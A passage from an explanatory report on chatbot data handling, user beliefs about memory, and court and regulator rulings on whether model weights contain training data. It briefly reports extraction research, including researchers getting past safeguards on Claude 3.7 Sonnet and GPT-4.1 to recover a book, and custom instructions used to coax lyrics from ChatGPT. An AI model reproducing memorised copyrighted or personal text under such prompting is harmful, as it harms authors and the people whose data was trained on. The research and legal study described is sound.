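Disclosure to other users was possible but less likely. OpenAI said at the time that it trained its models on users' prompts, so a later model might have memorised some of Samsung's code and reproduced it. Nobody is known to have obtained the code this way. A bug in ChatGPT had already shown some users the titles of other people's chats in March 2023, but those titles came from stored records rather than from a model's training.

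Samsung therefore had better reasons for its ban than the NSA gave for banning the Furby. Other companies were also worried. Gordon reports that Apple restricted ChatGPT and a Microsoft-owned coding tool, Amazon had warned its employees in January, and JPMorgan and Bank of America had reportedly banned ChatGPT.

### Italy's block and the annulled fine

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT there. WilmerHale's *Italy's Privacy Regulator Takes Action Against ChatGPT* (2023) lists the bug and the lack of any system to keep children out among the authority's reasons. Gazette.ie's *Italian watchdog's temporary block on ChatGPT* reports that the authority also saw "no legal basis" for collecting and processing so much personal data to train the model.

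Two weeks later, the authority set its conditions for lifting the block, published in Garante privacy's *ChatGPT*. OpenAI had to:

- explain how it processed data in a notice that people could read before signing up
- let people object to the use of their data for training, including people who had never used ChatGPT
- correct false statements about people, or erase them if correction was technically impossible
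- ask users their age, and later introduce proper age checks
- run a campaign on radio, on television, in newspapers and online about the use of personal data in training

ChatGPT returned to Italy about a month after the block began. In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million, which the company called "disproportionate", according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The authority found that OpenAI had trained on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not given users enough information. It also accused the company of failing to report the March 2023 breach or run the information campaign, and ordered a new six-month campaign.

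The Court of Rome annulled the entire order on 18 March 2026 because the Italian authority had lacked jurisdiction, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026). Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU base in February 2024, and under the GDPR the case should then have moved to Ireland. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law, and ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take up that question.

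Italy's block left people there without access to ChatGPT for a month, but it led to a clearer notice and a way to object to training. The authority's case did not depend on the belief that ChatGPT learned instantly, because a company needs a legal basis for training on personal data no matter when the training happens. The campaign might have corrected that belief among the public, but the annulment cancelled the order to run it.

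### What happens to a pasted secret

Suppose Jiho, an engineer at a chip company, pastes 40 lines of secret code into his personal ChatGPT account and asks for help with a bug. He has not changed any settings.

The code first enters the context of Jiho's chat. A stranger who asked about the code a second later would get the same kind of answer as before Jiho entered it. Jiho cannot switch this step off, because the model needs the code to find the bug.

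OpenAI saves the conversation to Jiho's account on its servers until he deletes it. Archiving the chat doesn't change how long OpenAI keeps it. A limited number of OpenAI employees and contractors may read users' content to investigate abuse or security incidents, provide support when users ask for it, handle legal matters or improve the models. Jiho can opt out of having his content used to improve the models, but not out of the other uses. If he deletes the chat, it disappears from his account immediately and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. OpenAI may keep it longer for security or legal reasons, or if it has already removed the link to his account. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat doesn't delete files the user has saved separately, so if Jiho uploaded the code as a file, he may have to delete that file as well.

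The product may also save a note to its memory, perhaps that Jiho writes software for testing chips. The note can affect his later chats, but not anyone else's. He can read and delete such notes or turn the memory feature off.

The code could affect a model's weights only if OpenAI later selected the conversation for training. Personal accounts, including the paid Plus and Pro plans, share data for training by default, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. Jiho can opt out, but only for new conversations. Even after he opts out, if he rates a reply, for example by clicking thumbs-up because the bug fix worked, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. The company takes steps to reduce personal information in its training data, but secret source code may not contain any, so a filter that removes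 names and addresses might leave all 40 lines intact.

For a stranger to get the code from a later model, the conversation would have to enter the training data, the filters would have to leave the code in, the model would have to memorise it, and somebody would have to write a prompt that extracted it. Suppose the chances of these steps, each given the one before, are 1 in 10, 1 in 2, 1 in 100 and 1 in 100. The chance that all four happen is

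0.1 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000005

or one in 200,000. These figures are invented, and the real ones would depend on the text and the model. They do show why an employer may reasonably worry more than an employee. If staff pasted 100,000 different secrets and each had this chance of leaking independently, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39%.

Someone who got into Jiho's account or the company's servers could read the code directly, without any of these steps, so the stored chat is the more immediate risk.

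### What the companies' terms allow

*How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI all collect conversations to improve their responses. The journalist Barrett (2026) reports in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* that most major chatbots do this by default for consumers.

The details differ. The table compares OpenAI's terms for consumers with those in Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, as they stood in the second half of 2026:

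| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the company train on chats? | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes for adults, unless they turn off "Keep Activity" | Yes, if the user allows it |
| What can remain after the user deletes a chat? | A copy for up to 30 days, with security and legal exceptions | Chats that human reviewers have seen, for up to three years | A copy for up to 30 days, or up to two years if software flags a breach of the rules |
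| What does the private mode do? | No training, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days | No training, but Google keeps the chat for 72 hours | No training |

Gemini deletes activity after 18 months by default, and users can choose three months, 36 months or no automatic deletion. Deleting a chat does not remove a copy that a human reviewer has seen, although Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. Turning off Keep Activity stops Google from using future chats for training, unless the user sends feedback. If they do, Google may use up to 24 hours of their chats and keep the reviewed material for up to three years. Human reviewers may look at chats for safety reasons whatever the setting.

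Paying for a chatbot does not necessarily buy more privacy. In November 2026, users of the technology forum Hacker News discussed a post about Google training on paying subscribers' chats. *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026) found that Google's help pages did not distinguish between free and paid plans.

Anthropic changed its terms in August 2025. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* gave existing users until 8 October to choose whether to let the company train on their chats. After that date, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. For those who agreed, the retention period rose from 30 days to five years. The change covered only new or resumed chats. Users who change their minds can stop future training on their chats, but Anthropic will not remove their data from models it has already trained or from training runs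 in progress.

Even careful readers can have trouble keeping up with the terms. According to one OpenAI help page, temporary chats can use existing memories if the user chooses to personalise them, but another page still says they do not use memories.

Business accounts have different rules. Unless the customer opts in, OpenAI does not train on content from ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise or its API, which lets other companies' software use its models. Administrators of Enterprise accounts decide how long to keep chats. OpenAI normally removes API inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days, and some customers have a "zero data retention" agreement under which OpenAI never stores them. Anthropic's 2025 changes did not apply to its commercial customers, and Google may apply different terms to work and school accounts.

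An ordinary business account still sends the text to outside servers, but the employer gets a contract, control over how long the text is kept, and a guarantee that it is not used for training by default. These terms address much of Samsung's concern about deletion and make it much less likely that a model will learn the text and reproduce it. Someone could still break into the servers and steal it.

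### What users believe about chatbot memory

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 Chinese users about ChatGPT's memory feature and found four mental models:

- Some thought that memory lasted only for the current conversation.
- Others thought that the company added their chats to the model's training data.
- A third group, often people with technical knowledge, thought that the system extracted or summarised useful points and stored them for later.
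- Many openly admitted that they did not know, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature.

The third description is closest to how the feature works. One participant correctly guessed that the system stores extracted points in a separate memory.

People who thought that a chatbot's memory ended with the conversation sometimes opened a new chat when it got stuck on a bad instruction. This usually works, but it does not erase a pasted secret from the company's logs or from any notes the product has saved.

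Other people confused memory with training. One participant asked whether memory meant taking past chats, relabelling them and putting them into the model for training. The memory feature does not work this way, but a company may separately do something like this when it builds a later model. The participant's worry about training was therefore reasonable, although switching off memory would not have addressed it.

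Zhang and colleagues interviewed only people aged 19 to 27, and their interviews cannot show how common each belief is. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, looked for misconceptions in real conversations. The researchers used language models to screen 11,429 conversations about Python programming, held between April 2023 and May 2024 with a free chatbot. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's models but had no web access, user accounts or memory between sessions. The researchers then read 754 conversations and found that 450 contained at least one request for something the chatbot could not do.

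| What the user seemed to expect | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Reading a web page or other online source | 221 |
| Calculating reliably, like a calculator | 85 |
| Running code | 84 |
| Producing images, sound or other non-text output | 62 |
| Remembering an earlier conversation | 8 |
| Using the person's own computer | 7 |
| Knowing about software newer than its training data | 6 |
| Clearing the session on command | 5 |

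Very few users mentioned an earlier conversation as if the chatbot could remember it. One asked it to recall an earlier instruction, and it correctly replied that it kept nothing between interactions. Another said their laptop had died during a previous conversation about physics, and the chatbot asked whether they would like to continue. That reply could strengthen the user's false belief by implying that the chatbot remembered the conversation.

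False beliefs about memory could be common despite the small numbers. A person who thinks a chatbot learns from them has little reason to mention it while asking for help with code. People who fear that it will learn their secrets may not type them. The free chatbot also required users to agree to share their transcripts, which would have put off many who worry most about privacy. But a request is not proof of a belief, since some users may have been testing what the chatbot could do.

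The category about newer software also differs from the fear of instant learning. Someone who asks for code that works with the latest version of a program may assume that the company constantly updates the model, or may not have thought about how old the model is. O'Brien and colleagues counted what users seemed to expect, but did not ask them what they thought happened to the text they typed.

### The notes that ChatGPT saved

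*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what ChatGPT's memory feature stores. The study used data from 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, each with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of use. The participants requested their data from OpenAI under the GDPR and then donated it.

The researchers found 2,050 saved notes, called memories, belonging to 65 of the 80 participants. The notes came from conversations containing 22,971 user messages, so about one message in 11 led to a note. The rate would be lower across all the participants' chats, because the researchers counted only conversations in which the product saved something.

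The researchers found explicit user requests for only 84 of these notes, or 4%. The product created the rest without a direct request that they could detect. OpenAI's documentation tells users that this can happen if they share something that might be useful later. The researchers searched for phrases such as "remember" and "add to memory", so they may have missed requests worded differently, but they would have had to miss hundreds to change the overall result much.

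About 28% of the notes contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 52%, including some of the same notes, described the user's feelings, wishes, beliefs or other mental states. One recorded a fear of failure about major career decisions. Around 7% contained data that the GDPR protects more strictly, most often about health. Among the participants with saved notes, 35% had at least one about their health, although OpenAI says in its documentation that it trains the system not to save sensitive information unless the user asks.

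Some of these percentages are approximate because the researchers used GPT-4o to classify the notes. When two researchers checked a sample of 100 notes, they agreed with each other 88% of the time but with the model only 74% of the time. The finding that the product saved sensitive notes is therefore more reliable than the exact share of notes that were sensitive.

The notes were mostly faithful to the conversations, with 84% based directly on something the user had provided. Accuracy makes memory more useful, but it also means that a note about someone's health reveals more if another person opens the account. Users who believe that a chatbot forgets each conversation would have no reason to look for such notes, and those who believe that the model has learned everything they typed might not realise they can read and delete them.

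### Public links and deleted chats

In the summer of 2025, ChatGPT conversations began to appear in Google's search results. Their users had created links to share them and selected an option that let search engines find them, perhaps without realising what this meant. OpenAI soon removed the option. The shared conversations were ordinary web pages, so anyone could read them without extracting anything from a model.

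The other event was a May 2025 court order in The New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI. It required the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations as possible evidence, including those it would normally erase, such as chats that people thought they had deleted. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, as well as API customers without a zero data retention agreement. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu, the version for universities.

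Some users were astonished to learn that a judge might examine their deleted chats. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege* quotes one such user's post, which was viewed more than a million times. OpenAI was preserving temporary chats too. Its normal policy had always allowed it to keep deleted chats for legal reasons, but users could easily have missed that exception.

OpenAI opposed the order as an invasion of privacy. It stored the data separately and limited access to a small legal and security team. The order did not let the company train on chats whose users had opted out. OpenAI's obligation to keep new chats indefinitely ended on 26 September 2025, but in October the company still held some data from April to September because The New York Times continued to demand it.

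The preservation order is good evidence that whether a delete button works depends on the law as well as on a company's promises. Users could have done little about the order after the fact. Customers with zero data retention were unaffected because OpenAI had never stored their text.

### Whether workplace bans worked

In June 2026 Samsung reversed its policy of restricting outside chatbots. Nam (2026), in *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations*, reports that its device division, which makes phones and appliances, opened ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to employees on 12 June. Samsung had encouraged staff to use Gauss, its own AI platform, which it is keeping because it connects to internal systems. Ten days later Lee (2026), in *OpenAI lands Samsung as major ChatGPT Enterprise customer*, reported a deal with OpenAI covering all employees in Korea and the device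 division's staff worldwide.

Samsung's temporary ban was a reasonable response to the options available in May 2023, and the later reversal does not prove that the ban failed. At the time, OpenAI was still developing a business version of ChatGPT, so the main choice was between a ban and consumer accounts with poor controls. By 2026 Samsung could buy accounts that had access controls and whose data was not used for training by default, and the models were much more useful. The disadvantages of a ban grew as the alternatives improved. Samsung said it made the change because it wanted employees to choose the tools best suited to their work.

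It is harder to judge whether the ban prevented leaks. Samsung does not appear to have published how many employees obeyed it, how many used chatbots on their own phones, or whether anyone pasted in more code. The staff survey helps little because it measured worry, not behaviour. It also took place in the same month as a leak that the memo described, which may have made staff more worried than usual.

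A ban could increase the risk if it drives people to personal accounts, where AI companies often train on chats by default and the employer cannot delete anything. Suppose that pasting a secret into a personal account is ten times as risky as pasting it into a business account. Banning chatbots is then safer than providing business accounts only if the ban stops more than 90% of the pasting. If 20% continues on personal accounts, the risk is twice as high as it would be with business accounts. However, a ban that stopped half of the pasting would still halve the risk compared with leaving everyone on personal accounts.

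To find out which of these happened, an employer would need to measure chatbot use before and after a ban, on its network and, through anonymous surveys, on personal devices. Network traffic alone would not be enough, because it falls whether employees stop using chatbots or switch to their phones.

Approved accounts have a similar weakness, because an engineer who is also signed in to a personal account may paste code into the wrong browser tab, where the consumer terms apply. An employer can reduce this risk by blocking personal accounts on work computers and keeping the approved service easy to reach.

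## Whether a language model contains the data it was trained on

If a company has trained a model on someone's chats and that person deletes them, what they can still demand from the company depends partly on whether the model's weights contain what they typed. The question also matters to songwriters and photographers, because copyright law restricts who may copy their work. Since 2024, data protection authorities and courts have disagreed about whether a model stores copies of its training data or only statistical patterns. Both can be true of the same model, because it can memorise some passages and keep almost nothing of others.

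### Hamburg's argument that a model holds no personal data

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, a German state regulator, argued in July 2024 that large language models do not store personal data, the information about identifiable people that the GDPR covers. Its discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, starts from how software prepares text for training, by splitting it into tokens and replacing each token with a number.

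The paper gives the example "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied"), which is split into eight tokens: "M", "ia", "Mü", "ller", "hat", "gel", "ogen" and a full stop. None of them refers to Mia Müller. The token "ogen" also ends the German word "personenbezogen" (relating to a person), and "gel" can begin "gelb" (yellow). After training, the model may assign a higher probability to "ller" after "Mü" than to "he", which would make "Mühe" (effort). The authority regards this as information about language, not about Mia Müller.

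It then compared tokens with items the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. Each of these identifies a particular person or something connected with them, and the authority found nothing in a model that does the same. It also rejected a comparison with encryption, because no key can restore a model's training data the way a decryption key restores the whole of an encrypted text. Denmark's authority had reached a similar conclusion in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report.

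Researchers had already made models output personal details from their training data. The Hamburg authority replied that a match between a model's output and its training data can be a coincidence, and that deliberate extraction takes expertise, time and access to the original data for comparison. Under EU case law, a means of identifying someone counts only if it is lawful and does not take disproportionate effort. The authority thought extraction might fail both tests. One team had reported spending $200, but the authority objected that this covered only 25 million queries and left out the researchers' time and the work of checking the output against nine terabytes of text.

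Three legal consequences follow from the authority's view:

- A company that keeps a language model on its server is not processing personal data merely by storing it.
- People can ask for access to their data, or for its correction or erasure, in what goes into a chatbot and what comes out, but not in the model.
- A developer needs a legal basis for training on personal data, but a developer's breach does not make it unlawful for another company to use the model.

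If a chatbot falsely claimed that Mia Müller had lied, she could demand that the company running it correct the claim, but not that it change the model's weights.

A printed biography consists of letters, none of which refers to anyone, and a digital photograph is a list of numbers. Both still hold information about a person, because someone can recover it from the arrangement of the parts. The argument from tokens would wrongly imply that they don't. The argument from effort is better, but it depends on how hard extraction is, which researchers can measure.

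### How a model comes to reproduce a passage

Memorisation results from ordinary training, which makes the real next token slightly more probable each time a passage appears. If a sentence appears only once, later adjustments to the weights usually blur most of its detail. If the lyrics of a hit song appear on hundreds of websites, training repeats nearly the same adjustment hundreds of times, and the model may give each correct word a probability close to 1.

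The chance that the model reproduces a whole passage is the product of these probabilities:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N

where each p is the probability of the correct next token, given the prompt and all the correct tokens before it. For a passage of 50 tokens, or about 40 words, with a probability of 0.986 for each token,

P = 0.986^50 ≈ 0.49

or about one half. If each probability is 0.9, P falls to about 0.005, and if each is 0.5, P is less than one in a hundred trillion. A model therefore has to be almost certain of every word to reproduce a long passage reliably.

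The Hamburg authority's point about coincidence is sound for short facts. A program that guesses someone's birthday at random will be right about once in 365 attempts. But a model that has not memorised a page of a novel has practically no chance of producing it word for word.

Many people can also put the same question to a chatbot many times. If each attempt has a probability p of producing the passage, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

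1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.01 and 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63, or 63%. The formula assumes that the software picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. If it always picks the most probable token, an identical prompt should produce an identical reply, so repeating the prompt does not help.

A model gives every passage some probability above zero, so researchers have to choose a threshold for calling a passage memorised. When they have the model's weights, they can calculate that probability without waiting for the model to generate the passage, by running the model on the passage and reading off the probability of each token.

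No model of ordinary size could memorise all of its training text. A model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. If its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens averaging four bytes each, the training text would take up 60 terabytes, more than 400 times as much. But the text of a novel takes up about a megabyte at most, so the weights have ample room for some novels.

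### How much of a book researchers can recover

In an early experiment, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered hundreds of memorised passages from GPT-2, a small model by later standards (*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, 2021). Nasr, Carlini and colleagues extracted training data from ChatGPT in 2023, at the $200 cost that the Hamburg authority discussed. Both teams searched for any memorised text, so their results are weak evidence of how much of a particular work a model has memorised.

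Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, using dozens of books and more than a dozen models whose weights anyone can download. They cut each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50.

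The results varied widely by model and by book, and most of the models had not memorised most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce 50-token passages at least half the time. Llama 1 65B, a model of similar size from the previous year, had memorised 4.4%. For *Sandman Slim*, a less famous fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, the figure for Llama 3.1 70B was 0.13%.

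The 42% figure comes from a test that gave the model the real preceding text every time, which someone without the book could not do. But the researchers also got Llama 3.1 70B to generate nearly the entire Harry Potter book from only the first few tokens of the first chapter.

In January 2026 Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues reported a test of four commercial models in *Extracting books from production language models*. They could not inspect these models' weights, so they supplied the start of a book, repeatedly asked for more, and compared the output with the original. They counted only long stretches that matched almost word for word. These are the shares of the first Harry Potter book that they recovered:

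| Model | Share recovered | Did the researchers have to get past safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table does not rank the models by how much they had memorised. GPT-4.1 eventually refused to continue, so its low figure may reflect its safeguards more than what its weights contain. All four models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

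Famous books have turned out to be much easier to extract than the Hamburg authority suggested training data would be in general. However, they appear in training data many times, in full copies and in quotations. A private message that appears once is far less likely to be extracted, so these results are stronger evidence that a model contains a bestselling novel than that it contains someone's old chat.

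### The European Data Protection Board's test

In September 2024 Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which promotes consistency among Europe's data protection authorities, whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), adopted that December, concludes that such a model is not always anonymous, because personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights as mathematical objects. These objects may look nothing like the original text and still retain its information.

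The Board did not declare that all models contain personal data either. It told authorities to decide case by case and to accept a model as anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person in the training data:

- the likelihood that someone could extract that person's data from the model
- the likelihood that someone could obtain it through queries, whether or not they meant to

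Authorities have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They must also consider the cost and time involved, the technology available, and the possibility that the model reaches people who were not supposed to have it. Some models cannot pass this test, such as one fine-tuned on recordings of a person to imitate their voice.

The Board did not put a number on "insignificant", and the right number would depend on how many people use the model. Suppose a particular question makes a chatbot give a man's real home address once in a million replies. A neighbour who asked once would almost certainly not get it, but if people asked a million times, the chance that at least one of them got it would be 63%. Most people could not tell the real address from the false ones the chatbot also gave, which supports Hamburg's point that extraction is of limited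 use without the original for comparison. However, an old friend who half remembered the street could recognise the real address.

The Board and the Hamburg authority agree that the GDPR does not apply to running a model that holds no personal data, even if the developer trained it unlawfully. In Hamburg's view, no language model holds personal data, but the Board requires a company to provide evidence that its particular model is anonymous.

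If a model retains personal data, the Board expects a company that buys it to have checked where the training data came from and whether a court or regulator had found a breach. An authority that finds that a model was trained unlawfully may fine the developer or order it to erase part of the dataset. If partial erasure is not possible, the authority may order the developer to erase the whole dataset or even the model, provided this is proportionate. The authority may also consider that the developer could retrain the model.

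*Language models with and without personal data*, an analysis by the law firm VISCHER, takes a related approach. It treats the prompt as the means of identifying someone, and considers for each application whether anyone is reasonably likely to use that prompt. A model that only sorts invoices might therefore pose no problem, while the same weights might pose one in a public chatbot. This approach is sensible as long as the company also considers what happens if the weights leave the invoice system, as the Board requires.

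The Board's test is better than Hamburg's general rule because it lets regulators take account of new measurements. But it is harder to apply, because regulators need evidence about each model that often only the developer can produce.

### Nine songs in Munich

GEMA, a German organisation that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". On 11 November 2025 a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o models contained copies of the lyrics (LG München I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, 2025).

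Both sides accepted that the lyrics had been in the training data. GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT for each song's lyrics by title, and sometimes for the chorus or a particular verse. The chatbot did not search the web. Its replies differed from the originals in places, but the songs were clearly recognisable.

OpenAI argued that a user can get a chatbot to produce almost anything. To show this, it gave the chatbot 13 small puzzles, such as finding another word for "without breath" and multiplying six by six. Together, the answers formed lines from two of the songs. The judges thought this helped GEMA's case, because OpenAI's puzzles had supplied the words one by one, whereas GEMA's lawyers had given little more than a title. They also thought the lyrics were too long and complex to have appeared by chance.

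Some of GEMA's queries went through customised versions of ChatGPT whose instructions described the chatbot as an expert that could reproduce all lyrics correctly. These instructions may have made it more likely to answer, but they did not contain the lyrics.

EU copyright law covers reproduction "in any form", and German courts recognise a copy when a work is physically fixed in a way that lets people perceive it, with a device if necessary. The Munich judges found that the model's weights met this definition. They compared the weights to an MP3 file, which discards part of the sound but is still a copy of the music. OpenAI objected that nobody could point to where in the model a song was stored. The judges replied that a separate record of each song was unnecessary, since some JPEG files also scatter a picture's information throughout the file. They considered the details of how memorisation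 works irrelevant as long as the model could reproduce the lyrics.

OpenAI also relied on an exception for text and data mining, which lets developers copy works to analyse them for patterns. LG München I held that the exception covers copies made while preparing the training data but not copies that remain in the weights, because those serve no further analysis. The court added that if developers cannot prevent memorisation, the exception does not cover training on copyrighted works. This could greatly restrict developers, since they cannot easily predict which of millions of works a model will memorise.

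The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in its models and in its chatbot's replies, to disclose its related revenue and to pay damages. Each further violation could cost OpenAI up to €250,000. The court held the company responsible for the replies because the users' prompts were so simple.

### Getty's photographs in London

A week earlier, on 4 November 2025, the High Court in London had ruled on a lawsuit by the photo agency Getty Images against Stability AI, the maker of Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion generates images from written descriptions, but like a language model, it stores what it learned in training as weights, so the case raised a similar question.

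By the time of the judgment, Getty had accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK and had abandoned its claims about training and about the images that the model produced, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*. Getty still had a claim for secondary infringement, under which a company can be liable for importing or dealing in an "article" that it knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy".

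The judge, Joanna Smith, agreed that software held in the cloud can be an article. But Getty lost the claim because she found that the weights "do not store an infringing copy" (quoted by IRIS Merlin). She described them as purely the product of learned patterns and features.

The London and Munich courts reached seemingly contradictory rulings after hearing different arguments. Faegre Drinker (2025) points out that Getty did not argue that Stable Diffusion stored its photographs. Getty argued that the weights were an infringing copy because making them would have infringed copyright if Stability had trained the model in the UK. Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, likewise attributes the finding about storage to the evidence in the case. Smith was not asked to consider anything like the lyrics GEMA recovered, so her finding is weak evidence about whether a language model that can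 recite a novel stores it.

### Appeals and later rulings

OpenAI appealed, and the case was still before the Munich Court of Appeals in the summer of 2026, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026). Tobitt (2025) reported in December that Getty had also received permission to appeal, and Hogan Lovells lists that appeal as pending.

Getty argues in its appeal that an "infringing copy" need not involve an actual copy, so Getty could win without any court finding that the weights store its photographs. Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that Stability might still be able to avoid the effect of such a ruling. Users in the UK import the weights when they download the model, but not when they use the web version, which runs on servers abroad.

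On 31 July 2026 the Munich court ruled for GEMA again, this time against Suno, an American company whose software generates songs. The judgment, LG München I (2026), concerns six pieces of music, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", and forbids Suno to store them as parameters (weights) on servers in Germany. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports that the judges again treated memorisation as reproduction and rejected the exception for data mining. *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), in the journalists' union newsletter The Freelance, describes this as a direct contradiction of the Getty ruling. The Suno judgment is not final.

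GEMA's evidence against Suno shows why the number of attempts matters. Its staff and lawyers entered a song's original words, its title and a musical style, then compared the resulting music with the original. They entered the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" but four times for the chorus of "Mambo No. 5", and submitted the clearest match for each song. Suno makes two recordings per prompt. If each recording had a 1% chance of closely matching the song, the chance of at least one match would be 97% for "Atemlos" and 8% for "Mambo No. 5".

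A match within four prompts suggests that ordinary users would often get one too. A match picked from 352 recordings does not suggest this, but it can still be good evidence of memorisation, because a long melody is unlikely to appear by chance even in that many attempts. GEMA maintained that its other attempts had also produced infringing music.

The EU's Court of Justice may eventually settle part of the dispute for EU member states. On 3 November 2026, one of its advisers gave a non-binding opinion in a case that the Hungarian news publisher Like Company brought against Google. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, considers the questions about training inadmissible because nothing suggests that Google used the publisher's articles to train Gemini. He discusses them anyway and concludes that training on protected works involves reproducing them.

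Szpunar considers only the part of the case about Gemini's answers relevant. Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) reports that these answers may infringe publishers' rights. To produce them, the software retrieves articles from the web and places their text in the context, so the chatbot can copy an article that its weights do not contain. The judges had not yet ruled when EconoTimes' *EU Court Adviser Says Gemini Answers May Breach Press Publishers' Rights* (2026) covered the opinion. If they follow Szpunar on admissibility, they could decide the case without saying whether weights can be copies.

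American courts have approached the matter differently. When Kadrey and other writers sued Meta for training Llama on their books, the court did not analyse whether the model's weights were copies of the books (Taylor Wessing, 2025). It considered memorisation only as a possible source of harm to the market for the books, and found little proof that Llama reproduced them.

### What follows for deletion and copyright

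OpenAI's claim that its models reflect relationships between words and the Munich court's finding that they contain nine sets of lyrics could both be right, because a memorised song is a pattern so specific that it produces only that song. Neither description applies to everything in the training data. Someone who has heard that a model stores only patterns may not expect it to recite a novel.

How a company should handle a request to delete someone's data depends on whether anyone could realistically recover that data from the model. If nobody could, erasing the record from the training data keeps it out of later models, and retraining the existing model would cost a great deal for almost no benefit. If the model has memorised the data, the company has to do more than erase the record.

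A filter on the chatbot's replies is the cheapest remedy, but the data stays in the weights, and anyone who obtains them can run the model without the filter. Retraining the model without the data removes it more reliably. Because training data is hard to take out of a finished model, Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* lists both, along with licensing, as ways a developer might comply with the first Munich judgment. Neither remedy affects copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Removing duplicates before training is therefore a better precaution, because it makes memorisation less likely.

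A developer could also test for memorisation before releasing a model. It has the weights and the training data, so it could calculate how likely the model is to complete each name in a sample with that person's real address or telephone number. Regulators could compare these probabilities with the Board's standard of "insignificant" without anyone having to attack the finished product. The results would depend on the prompts the developer chose, so a regulator should be able to add its own.

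Under the Munich reasoning, a model whose weights contain a copyrighted work is itself an infringing copy. A filter would stop the chatbot from reciting a song but would not make the model lawful. If the weights hold only patterns, a songwriter can still object to copies the developer made while assembling the training data and to replies that reproduce the song. Whether the weights store the work matters most when neither of those claims is available, as happened to Getty, which could not show that any training had taken place in the UK.

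The answer can also differ between two authors in the same lawsuit. J.K. Rowling could show a court that Llama 3.1 70B reproduces much of her first Harry Potter book, but Kadrey could show almost no reproduction of *Sandman Slim*, even if Meta had copied both books in full to train the model.

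## What helps people and institutions form accurate beliefs

Better information about a machine can change what people know without changing what they do. George McGee knew that his Tesla was not self-driving, but he still took his eyes off the road. Whether a correction makes people's beliefs more accurate is therefore a separate question from whether it improves their decisions. Most of the experiments use quiz questions, puzzles or imagined products, so they are better evidence about beliefs than about everyday behaviour.

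### How certain a chatbot sounds

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and these probabilities are often a fair guide to whether the answer is right, but users normally see only the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of this information users miss. They tested 301 people in the United States with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old models. In the first experiment, 122 people read a model's answer and its usual explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was correct.

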